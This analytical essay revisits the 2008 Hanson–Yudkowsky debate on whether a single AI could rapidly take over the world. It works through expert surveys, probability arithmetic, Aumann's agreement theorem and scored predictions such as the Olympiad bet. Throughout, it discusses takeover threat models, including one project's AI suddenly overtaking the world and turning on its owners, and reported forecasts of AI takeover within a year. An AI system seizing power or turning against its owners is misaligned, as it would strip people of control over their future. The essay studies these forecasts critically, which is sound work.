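| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years; within 30 | Human-level AI exists | 10%; 75% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years; within 30 | Human-level AI exists | 10% each time; 50%, 60% and 60% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2016 | Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years; within 30 | Human-level AI exists | 20%; 80% |
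| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | 10% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Better software packs over 3 years of AI progress into one; over 10 years | AI has automated AI research | About 60%; about 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's worried group and sceptics, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | None | 20%; 0.12% |
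| Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | None | 62%; 70% |
| Hanson, 2023 | One small project's AI suddenly overtakes the world and turns on its owners | None | "Much less than one percent" |

Only Hanson's figure, in the last row, is for something close to the 2008 claim. The rows about speed don't cover whether one project gains the power alone, and neither do recent definitions of an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI improving so fast that years of advances take months or less, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). They estimate that progress could become ten times as fast in about a year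 and a half if nothing holds it back.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. Even if all of them had expected one, that would not have shown that they expected a single winner.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are even harder to compare with the 2008 numbers, because an overwhelmingly powerful AI could treat people well, and people could use ordinary AIs to cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The dangers he listed included engineered viruses and cyberattacks, which don't require one AI to become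 more powerful than the rest of the world.

The two-year questions are the most useful for comparison. Almost any AI that rose as Yudkowsky described would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching their level, so consistent forecasters can't give the 2008 claim a much higher probability than their answer to the two-year question. For the median respondent, that means at most about 10%, which is far below Yudkowsky's 70% but consistent with Hanson's figure. The average answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 19%, however, so some respondents must have given much higher figures.

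### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

The two-year answers assume that human-level AI exists. To remove the condition, a forecaster has to multiply by the chance that it arrives by some date. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave it a 50% chance by 2047, so the calculation is:

P(human-level AI by 2047, then vastly better AI within two years) = 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%

The result depends heavily on the date chosen. Grace and colleagues also report a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, which would lower the estimate to only 1%. Yudkowsky's 70% was for the century after 2008, and someone who considers human-level AI 95% likely by 2108 would get 9.5%.

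To turn any of these results into an estimate of the 2008 claim, the forecaster still has to multiply it by the chance that the claim's other conditions are met. If that chance is one in five, the 5% becomes 1%.

Multiplying the medians from two questions also gives only a rough estimate, because people who expect AI early may be more likely to expect it to improve fast. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 90% chance and a fast rise after it a 30% chance, while another gives 10% and 2%. Their average answers, 50% and 16%, multiply to 8%. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers first gives overall chances of 27% and 0.2%, which average almost 14%.

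The estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median date was more than 69 years later when the survey asked about the full automation of labour instead. In the newest edition of the survey the gap was 56 years, and the date for automating every occupation was 2098. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job.

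### Statements from 2026

Individual researchers gave some much higher figures in 2026, but for different events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that humanity dies out within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Because that figure is conditional, Williams's overall estimate could still match Hubinger's if he thought regulation was likely.

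Polls can also mislead when readers mistake a share of respondents for a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll in which 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. That doesn't mean they put the chance at 30.4%, since a person can find something very plausible at 20% or at 80%.

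METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted several new forecasts in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress considerably. The term means roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%, and considers it an unlikely but realistic possibility that humanity will lose control of its future that year.

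thezvi also reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. Christiano had long argued for a gradual takeoff, so this is a striking forecast, but it doesn't make him a convert to the 2008 claim. A takeover in 2027 would come after public warnings and from systems that already do much of their makers' work. It could happen exactly as he fears and still fail the tests of "without warning" and "nearly powerless".

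Yudkowsky no longer offers a percentage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that everyone would die if companies built superhuman AI with present methods. They word this claim as nearly certain, but they don't estimate how fast the AI would gain power or how likely anyone is to build it, so the claim can't replace his 70% in a comparison with Hanson.

### Why the gap troubled both men

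A lasting disagreement was awkward for Hanson and Yudkowsky because of a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. It shows that if two Bayesians start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities, learn different things, and now put the chance of some event at 70% and 1% respectively. Suppose also that these estimates are common knowledge, as the theorem requires, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. In every situation consistent with that common knowledge, Ann's estimate is 70%, whatever she learned, since otherwise her estimate would not be common knowledge. An average of 70%s is 70%, so their shared starting probabilities must give the event a 70% chance across all these situations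 taken together. The same argument about Bob gives 1%. One set of probabilities can't give both answers, so estimates that are common knowledge must be equal.

Hanson had studied the theorem's implications for ordinary people well before 2008. He and the economist Tyler Cowen argued in "Are Disagreements Honest?" that people keep disagreeing largely because each believes he reasons better than others. Because people also disapprove of others who think this way, Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest.

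Yudkowsky addressed the problem in two posts near the end of the debate, both included in Hanson and Yudkowsky. In "True Sources of Disagreement", he wrote that the hard part of settling a dispute is for each side to find the real reasons for its own beliefs, which nobody else can do for it. He had tired himself out on a walk asking himself why he believed that a few large insights would solve much of the AI problem.

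Yudkowsky then guessed at the source of the dispute. He thought Hanson's forecasts were full of closed boxes, by which he meant minds much like human ones but cheaper and more numerous. He preferred to look inside the box and ask how a mind could work better, and admitted that he seldom thought about more than one box at a time. This describes the quarrel over "local" well, because someone who studies many similar boxes will notice trade and copying, while someone who studies one will notice what happens when it changes.

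"The Mechanics of Disagreement" starts with the example of a fair coin that has already landed. One reasoner reports an 80% chance of heads, so they must have seen evidence favoring heads by 4 to 1. A second reasoner hears this and answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the second trusted the first completely and had separate evidence, that evidence must have favored tails by 12 to 1, and the first should now accept 25% as well.

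But people don't completely trust each other or themselves. The first reasoner's evidence may have looked like 40 to 1 for heads, and he may have cut it to 4 to 1 to allow for his own mistakes. The second may think he should have cut it to 2 to 1. In that case the second reasoner's own evidence was only 6 to 1 for tails. If the first still values his own evidence at 4 to 1, his combined odds are 4 to 6, a 40% chance of heads. The second can stay at 25% and the first at 40%, because they disagree about how far to trust the first reasoner.

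Yudkowsky thought this was the hardest kind of disagreement to resolve. Each person can see more of his own thinking than anyone else can, but also has a motive to overrate it. The two men must have given each other's conclusions little weight, because their 2008 estimates were so far apart. If they had started at 1% and 70% and weighted both estimates equally, by taking the geometric mean of the odds, they would have met at about 13%.

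### Which assumptions fail

The theorem requires both people to estimate the same event and to know each other's figures. Hanson and Yudkowsky only partly met these conditions, because the 70% was for a loosely worded event. Clearer wording could have fixed this, but it would probably not have closed most of the gap between their estimates.

The assumption of a shared starting point, which Haggstrom also questioned, is a more serious problem. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past events resemble self-improving AI, so they also disagreed about what to believe before looking at any details of the technology.

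The theorem also assumes that people see every consequence of what they know, an assumption that fails badly here. By December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had told each other most of their relevant facts and were arguing about what followed from them. The theorem is about people with different private information, so it is of little use when two people read the same history of brains and farming and draw opposite conclusions. Each could still have treated the other's conclusion as a sign of a possible mistake in his own reasoning.

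### The sceptics and the worried forecasters

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on an attempt to resolve a very similar gap. In April and May 2023 it had brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and eleven worried experts in the field. The participants tried to understand why they disagreed about an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

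The worried group put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In odds, these differ by a factor of about 208, or 7.7 bits, which is close to the gap between 1% and Yudkowsky's 70%.

The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They concentrated on questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include each person's forecasts of catastrophe conditional on how the cruxes turn out.

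A crux can matter a lot to someone and still hardly narrow such a gap, because a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% thinks an alarming result has a 10% chance of happening and would raise their estimate fivefold, to 0.6%. That is still far below 20%, and the estimate must fall to about 0.07% if the result doesn't happen.

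Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The later journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration". The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed so strongly, so it can't show how most forecasters would respond. But it does make it hard to attribute the gap to participants not having heard the other side's arguments.

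According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the remaining disagreement was mainly about the distant future and who had the burden of proof. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could go very badly, but not so completely or so soon.

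No forecast for 2030 can settle who has the burden of proof. People who think an unprecedented disaster needs exceptional evidence will start with a tiny probability, while those who think minds more capable than ours are dangerous until proven safe will start with a large one. Hanson took the first position in 2008, when he put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky.

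## What the years since 2008 say about the two positions

By late 2026 no AI had gone suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, which slightly favours Hanson. The ratio of the probabilities two forecasters gave to the actual outcome, expressed in bits, measures how much better one did than the other. If the question closed today with a "no", a forecaster who had put the claim at 1% would have given that outcome 99%, and one who had put it at 10% would have given it 90%. The ratio is 1.1, or 0.14 bits in favour of the forecaster at 1%. If the answer were "yes", the ratio would be 10, or 3.3 bits, in favour of the forecaster at 10%. It would take about twenty-four questions like this, all ending in "no", to offset a single "yes".

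A century without a takeoff would count more heavily against Yudkowsky's own 70%, by about 1.7 bits. But his figure was for the century up to 2108, of which only eighteen years have passed. If he had spread the 70% evenly over the century, he would have expected a 12.6% chance of a takeoff by now. Its absence would then lower his estimate for the whole century from 70% to about 66% and favor Hanson by only 0.19 bits. Even 0.19 bits is probably too much, because both men agreed in 2008 that progress so far did not strongly suggest machine intelligence within a few decades.

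The smaller predictions they made are more useful. Some test a premise of the 2008 claim, such as that a small project could have enough hardware. Others mainly test the judgment of the man who made them, which matters only for deciding how much to trust his other estimates.

### A review fifteen years on

In 2023 a reviewer on the forum LessWrong searched Hanson and Yudkowsky's e-book for predictions to check against later events. Working from one document made it harder to pick only examples that suited one side, and it let the reviewer compare two forecasters on each topic. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

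Five predictions had fairly clear results. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, the hand-entered database of facts, and on whether AI would come before brain emulation. Hanson did better on whether AI projects could share knowledge, whether they could share improvements, and how much computing power mattered. The reviewer put Hanson a little ahead overall, but thought other ways of weighting the topics could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The two results on sharing are nearly the same result, and counting them as one makes the score two each.

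Commenters disagreed with the verdict, sometimes on points the reviewer had called clear. One would have sided with Yudkowsky on shared knowledge, since developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Another thought Yudkowsky had made a few major mistakes but that his other arguments could be repaired, and did not know how to defend Hanson's position. A third thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, because Hanson seemed to expect intelligence to need custom engineering for many separate skills, in which case large neural networks should hardly have worked at all.

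### Cyc

In a post called "I Heart Cyc", published on 1 December 2008, Hanson praised the Cyc database's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and wrote that no other source came near it. He expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowing a lot mattered as much as Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, believed.

In reply, Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count, but he thought almost everything else in it was fake knowledge. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. Language models suggest that each had a point. They receive text as arbitrary numbers, so consistently renumbering it before training would not change what they learn, but scrambling the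 numbers after training would leave them unable to converse.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc itself. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to accumulate about 30 million assertions. Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, which never came. Hanson had acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Some researchers still want something like it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge as a goal that persists in the field. But the leading AI systems did not need to import Cyc's facts.

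Hanson had also used Cyc to argue that if the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, an AI is less likely to pull ahead suddenly by redesigning its own architecture. He lost his best example when Cyc failed, but the failure did not refute his argument, because the systems that succeeded also needed an enormous amount of knowledge. They got it from existing text instead of having people enter it fact by fact.

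### AI before brain emulation

Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, in two to six decades. Yudkowsky expected AI first, but said of the date, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". AI has since advanced enormously. The reviewer judged in 2023 that emulation was as distant as it had been in 2008, and nobody had run an emulated human brain by late 2026. Hanson's range only begins in 2028, so his dates could still be right, but emulation coming before AI looks much less likely than it did in 2008.

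Whether emulations or AI come first affects Hanson's probability, since emulations would have been strong rivals to any later AI, but the effect is limited. Suppose he gave AI a 40% chance of coming first and thought the 2008 claim was impossible if it didn't. An overall estimate of 1% would then rise to 2.5% once he learned that AI would come first. If he was wrong about emulation, correcting for that might therefore double or triple his estimate, which would still be far below Yudkowsky's 70%.

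### Computing power against algorithms

In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute was asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself. He did not think this required enormous computers. In the debate he guessed that a mind roughly as intelligent as a human could probably run on an ordinary 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on one from 1996. He thought a superintelligent designer could get such a mind to run on a much smaller computer. He expected better algorithms to drive most of the growth in an intelligence explosion.

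Hanson wrote less about hardware, but his remark in 2011 that cheaper computers let people "implement old methods more vigorously" describes the following decade well. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network than before in about a week. According to the reviewer, the computing power used for training then doubled every six months until 2020. That is sixteen doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. People who shared Yudkowsky's view would not have expected so much of the progress to depend on computing power.

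One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 might have taken years to invent the methods that make good use of modern chips, but if they had been sent today's research papers instead, they could have made fast progress on hardware they had or could build. Another commenter pointed out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and that a laptop could already run a respectable language model in 2023. The reviewer replied that such models were much less capable than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky had described a mind that could go on learning, which they could not.

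Yudkowsky later blamed the huge amounts of computing power on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", arguing that cleverer people could have managed with much less. What people have built in the last eighteen years can't refute this or give it much support, because the desktop guess is about what the best possible program could do, and nobody knows what that program looks like.

Algorithms have also mattered a great deal. If AI software keeps tripling in efficiency each year, then in a little over six years one chip could do a training run that needs a thousand today. But a small project would miss any improvements that work only at large scale.

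Of the four topics, hardware bears most directly on the 2008 claim. An AI that needs a large data centre is unlikely to begin as an obscure project, and its owner is unlikely to be "nearly powerless". Its use of electricity and chips also makes it harder to hide. But heavy spending on hardware also helps Yudkowsky's case, because if someone now discovered how to run a capable mind on a desktop, companies would already own enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. The evidence makes a weak start less likely but does not rule out a fast rise after a major discovery.

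### Learned content against architecture

Hanson credited human power mainly to culture. He thought, for example, that the rest of humanity would outcompete a group of people whose brains had a better architecture but who lived isolated in a forest. Yudkowsky pointed to other animals, which had been developing their ways of life for millions of years longer than humans. People overtook them because the human brain could learn things that theirs could not.

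In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than earlier versions of AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought this looked much more like his view than Hanson's, because after three days of learning a machine had surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, without using any of it. Hanson thought it was very small evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge.

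Yudkowsky had expected an answer of this kind. Go has simple, fully known rules, so a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing. He suggested that Hanson's side might now say that some facts about the real world take a long time to learn, however fast a machine thinks. If so, he wanted them to write that assumption down so everyone could watch for signs that it was wrong.

Later systems gave Hanson more support. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, first had to learn from human games. Language models depend far more on human content, since developers train them on a large part of what people have written. The reviewer noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed eighteen authors for the work on data, more than for the architecture. Even so, the reviewer did not think either man had made clear enough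 predictions to claim he was right.

By 2025 developers were combining the two approaches. For a mathematics competition that summer, Google trained a language model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises. Google also gave the model high-quality solutions and some general hints. The system had learned from both human writing and its own practice, so we can't tell from its success how well it would have done with only one of them.

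Dependence on human content would slow a takeoff only if an AI had trouble getting that content. Published text is easy to get, and Yudkowsky expected his AI to read plenty of it. The need for knowledge that nobody has yet written down, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run, would slow a takeoff much more. AlphaGo Zero could not test this, because everything it had to discover followed from the rules of Go.

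### Yudkowsky's claim that reality went further

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that later events had supported his position more than Hanson's, and that reality had turned out even more extreme than he had argued. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training for many domains, and Yudkowsky had replied that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. Then GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did many kinds of task with a simpler architecture than even Yudkowsky had expected.

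The reviewer searched the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. He predicted that an AI biologist could also learn other jobs, which fits the breadth of today's language models well. But a system can have broad abilities without having a simple design.

The dispute over whether AI depends on a few large insights or many small ones is even harder to judge. Yudkowsky estimated that about ten large insights were still missing, and possibly only one or two. The reviewer sided with Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. A commenter objected that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that most of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from computing power and engineering. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, because whether a change counts as one large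 insight or many small ones depends on how finely people divide it.

### Garfinkel's critique

In 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers, because Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky had thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel also thought that being very confident of a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, when supporters of the idea had not yet dealt with many possible objections.

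Critics disliked that Garfinkel had chosen examples that counted against Yudkowsky, though he had openly called them cherry-picked. One critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most other people avoid a mixed record only by never making large claims. The critic also thought readers should pay more attention to the general direction of Yudkowsky's thinking than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for his overconfidence.

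Garfinkel conceded that he had not defended his main conclusion well enough and should have explained how he found his examples. He still distinguished between having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities. By 2022 the people he was writing for already took AI risk seriously, so they needed to know whether the risk was nearer to 5% or 99%.

Yudkowsky saw very early that machine intelligence would matter, but that is no reason to think his 70% was closer to the truth than Hanson's 10%. His mistakes don't make Hanson's figure more accurate either, and nobody has reviewed Hanson's whole career in the same way.

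### The Olympiad forecasts

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a disagreement they could test. They had trouble because, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, both expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to end with everyone suddenly dying. Their forecasts for any ordinary year were therefore much the same.

They eventually disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians. About 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which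 he specified in advance would usually be the sixth.

Christiano then calculated that Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had, and that Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit otherwise. There was some confusion over the deadline. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had at one point mentioned the end of 2025, while the terms of the forecast required the AI to exist before the summer 2025 contest.

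In July 2025 two companies reported gold-level results at the Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers but did not inspect the system. A year earlier, Google's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, but they had taken up to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language.

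OpenAI announced its result two days before Google. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked without tools or internet access and that its success did not come from a narrow, task-specific method. The market later resolved to "yes", and a comment under Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

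Yudkowsky won, but the outcome surprised both men. He had given it a 16% chance and his opponent 8%, which correspond to 2.6 and 3.6 bits of surprise. One commenter under the 2022 post had given it 30%. The result is therefore at least as good evidence that both men underestimated progress in AI as it is for either man's theory.

The medal also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that an Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but that in 2025 only one was hard. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25. He rated the sixth 50, a level only two other Olympiad problems have reached since 2000, and neither company's model found the right answer to it. Google had already reported a model that solved a problem rated 30, so Epoch AI thought the medals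 mainly showed that models had become more reliable. The sixth problem was also the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his more confident forecast held up that year.

Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal could raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineers' effort and less on smooth improvement as models grew. That change multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The same factor would raise an estimate of 1% for the 2008 claim to about 2.3%, and an estimate of 10% to about 21%.

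Even these changes are probably too large for the 2008 claim, because it also requires a single winner. Christiano warned that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few companies had invested in proving theorems by 2022, so a jump there would be weak evidence about whether jumps occur in crowded and profitable fields. The result also looked fairly gradual. Google went from a silver-medal score to a gold-medal score in a year, and two competitors solved the same five problems at the same Olympiad. This is roughly what Hanson would expect in a field where nobody gets far ahead.

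### Why so few predictions could be scored

On 1 December 2008, Hanson commented on a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions about technology. He wrote that scoring such a list fairly would require a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same things. Most of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's own predictions had neither.

| Prediction | Probabilities from both | Deadline | Agreed way to decide |
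|---|---|---|---|
| A single AI's sudden rise to power | A bound from Hanson; a loosely worded 70% from Yudkowsky | 2108, for the 70% | No |
| Cyc's prospects | No | No | No |
| AI or emulation first | No, only "probably" | No | Partly: whichever arrives first |
| Computing power or algorithms | No | No | No |
| Human content or architecture | No | No | No |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8% and 16%, from Christiano and Yudkowsky | 2025 | Yes, apart from some confusion over the date |

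When Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that history had favoured him over Hanson, one critic objected that he had too much freedom in deciding what counted as a success, and added, "Log score or it didn't happen." Another complained that people who applied this standard to Yudkowsky's successes accepted equally vague evidence of his failures. The complaint is fair, because vagueness weakens the evidence in both cases. A later comment on the 2023 review compared this kind of forecasting to astrology, in which the skill is to write things that readers will later interpret as correct.

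The reviewer concluded that tested economic concepts had helped Hanson predict sharing between AI projects, while Yudkowsky did worse on computing power, where he reasoned from his own reading of human evolution. This favors Hanson's approach, but the evidence is a handful of related predictions that one person selected and scored.

Even a well-worded question can provide very little evidence. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% for the Olympiad was right. He then had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit on Christiano and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, an average gain of only 0.05 bits. He would need about sixty independent questions like it to expect a lead of 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1. If one forecaster says 70% and the other says 30%, the one whose probability is right can expect to gain about half a bit per question, so six questions would be enough. Christiano had offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky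 chose, and they discussed self-driving cars, machine translation and the profits of AI companies, but they didn't find a question that divided them that sharply.
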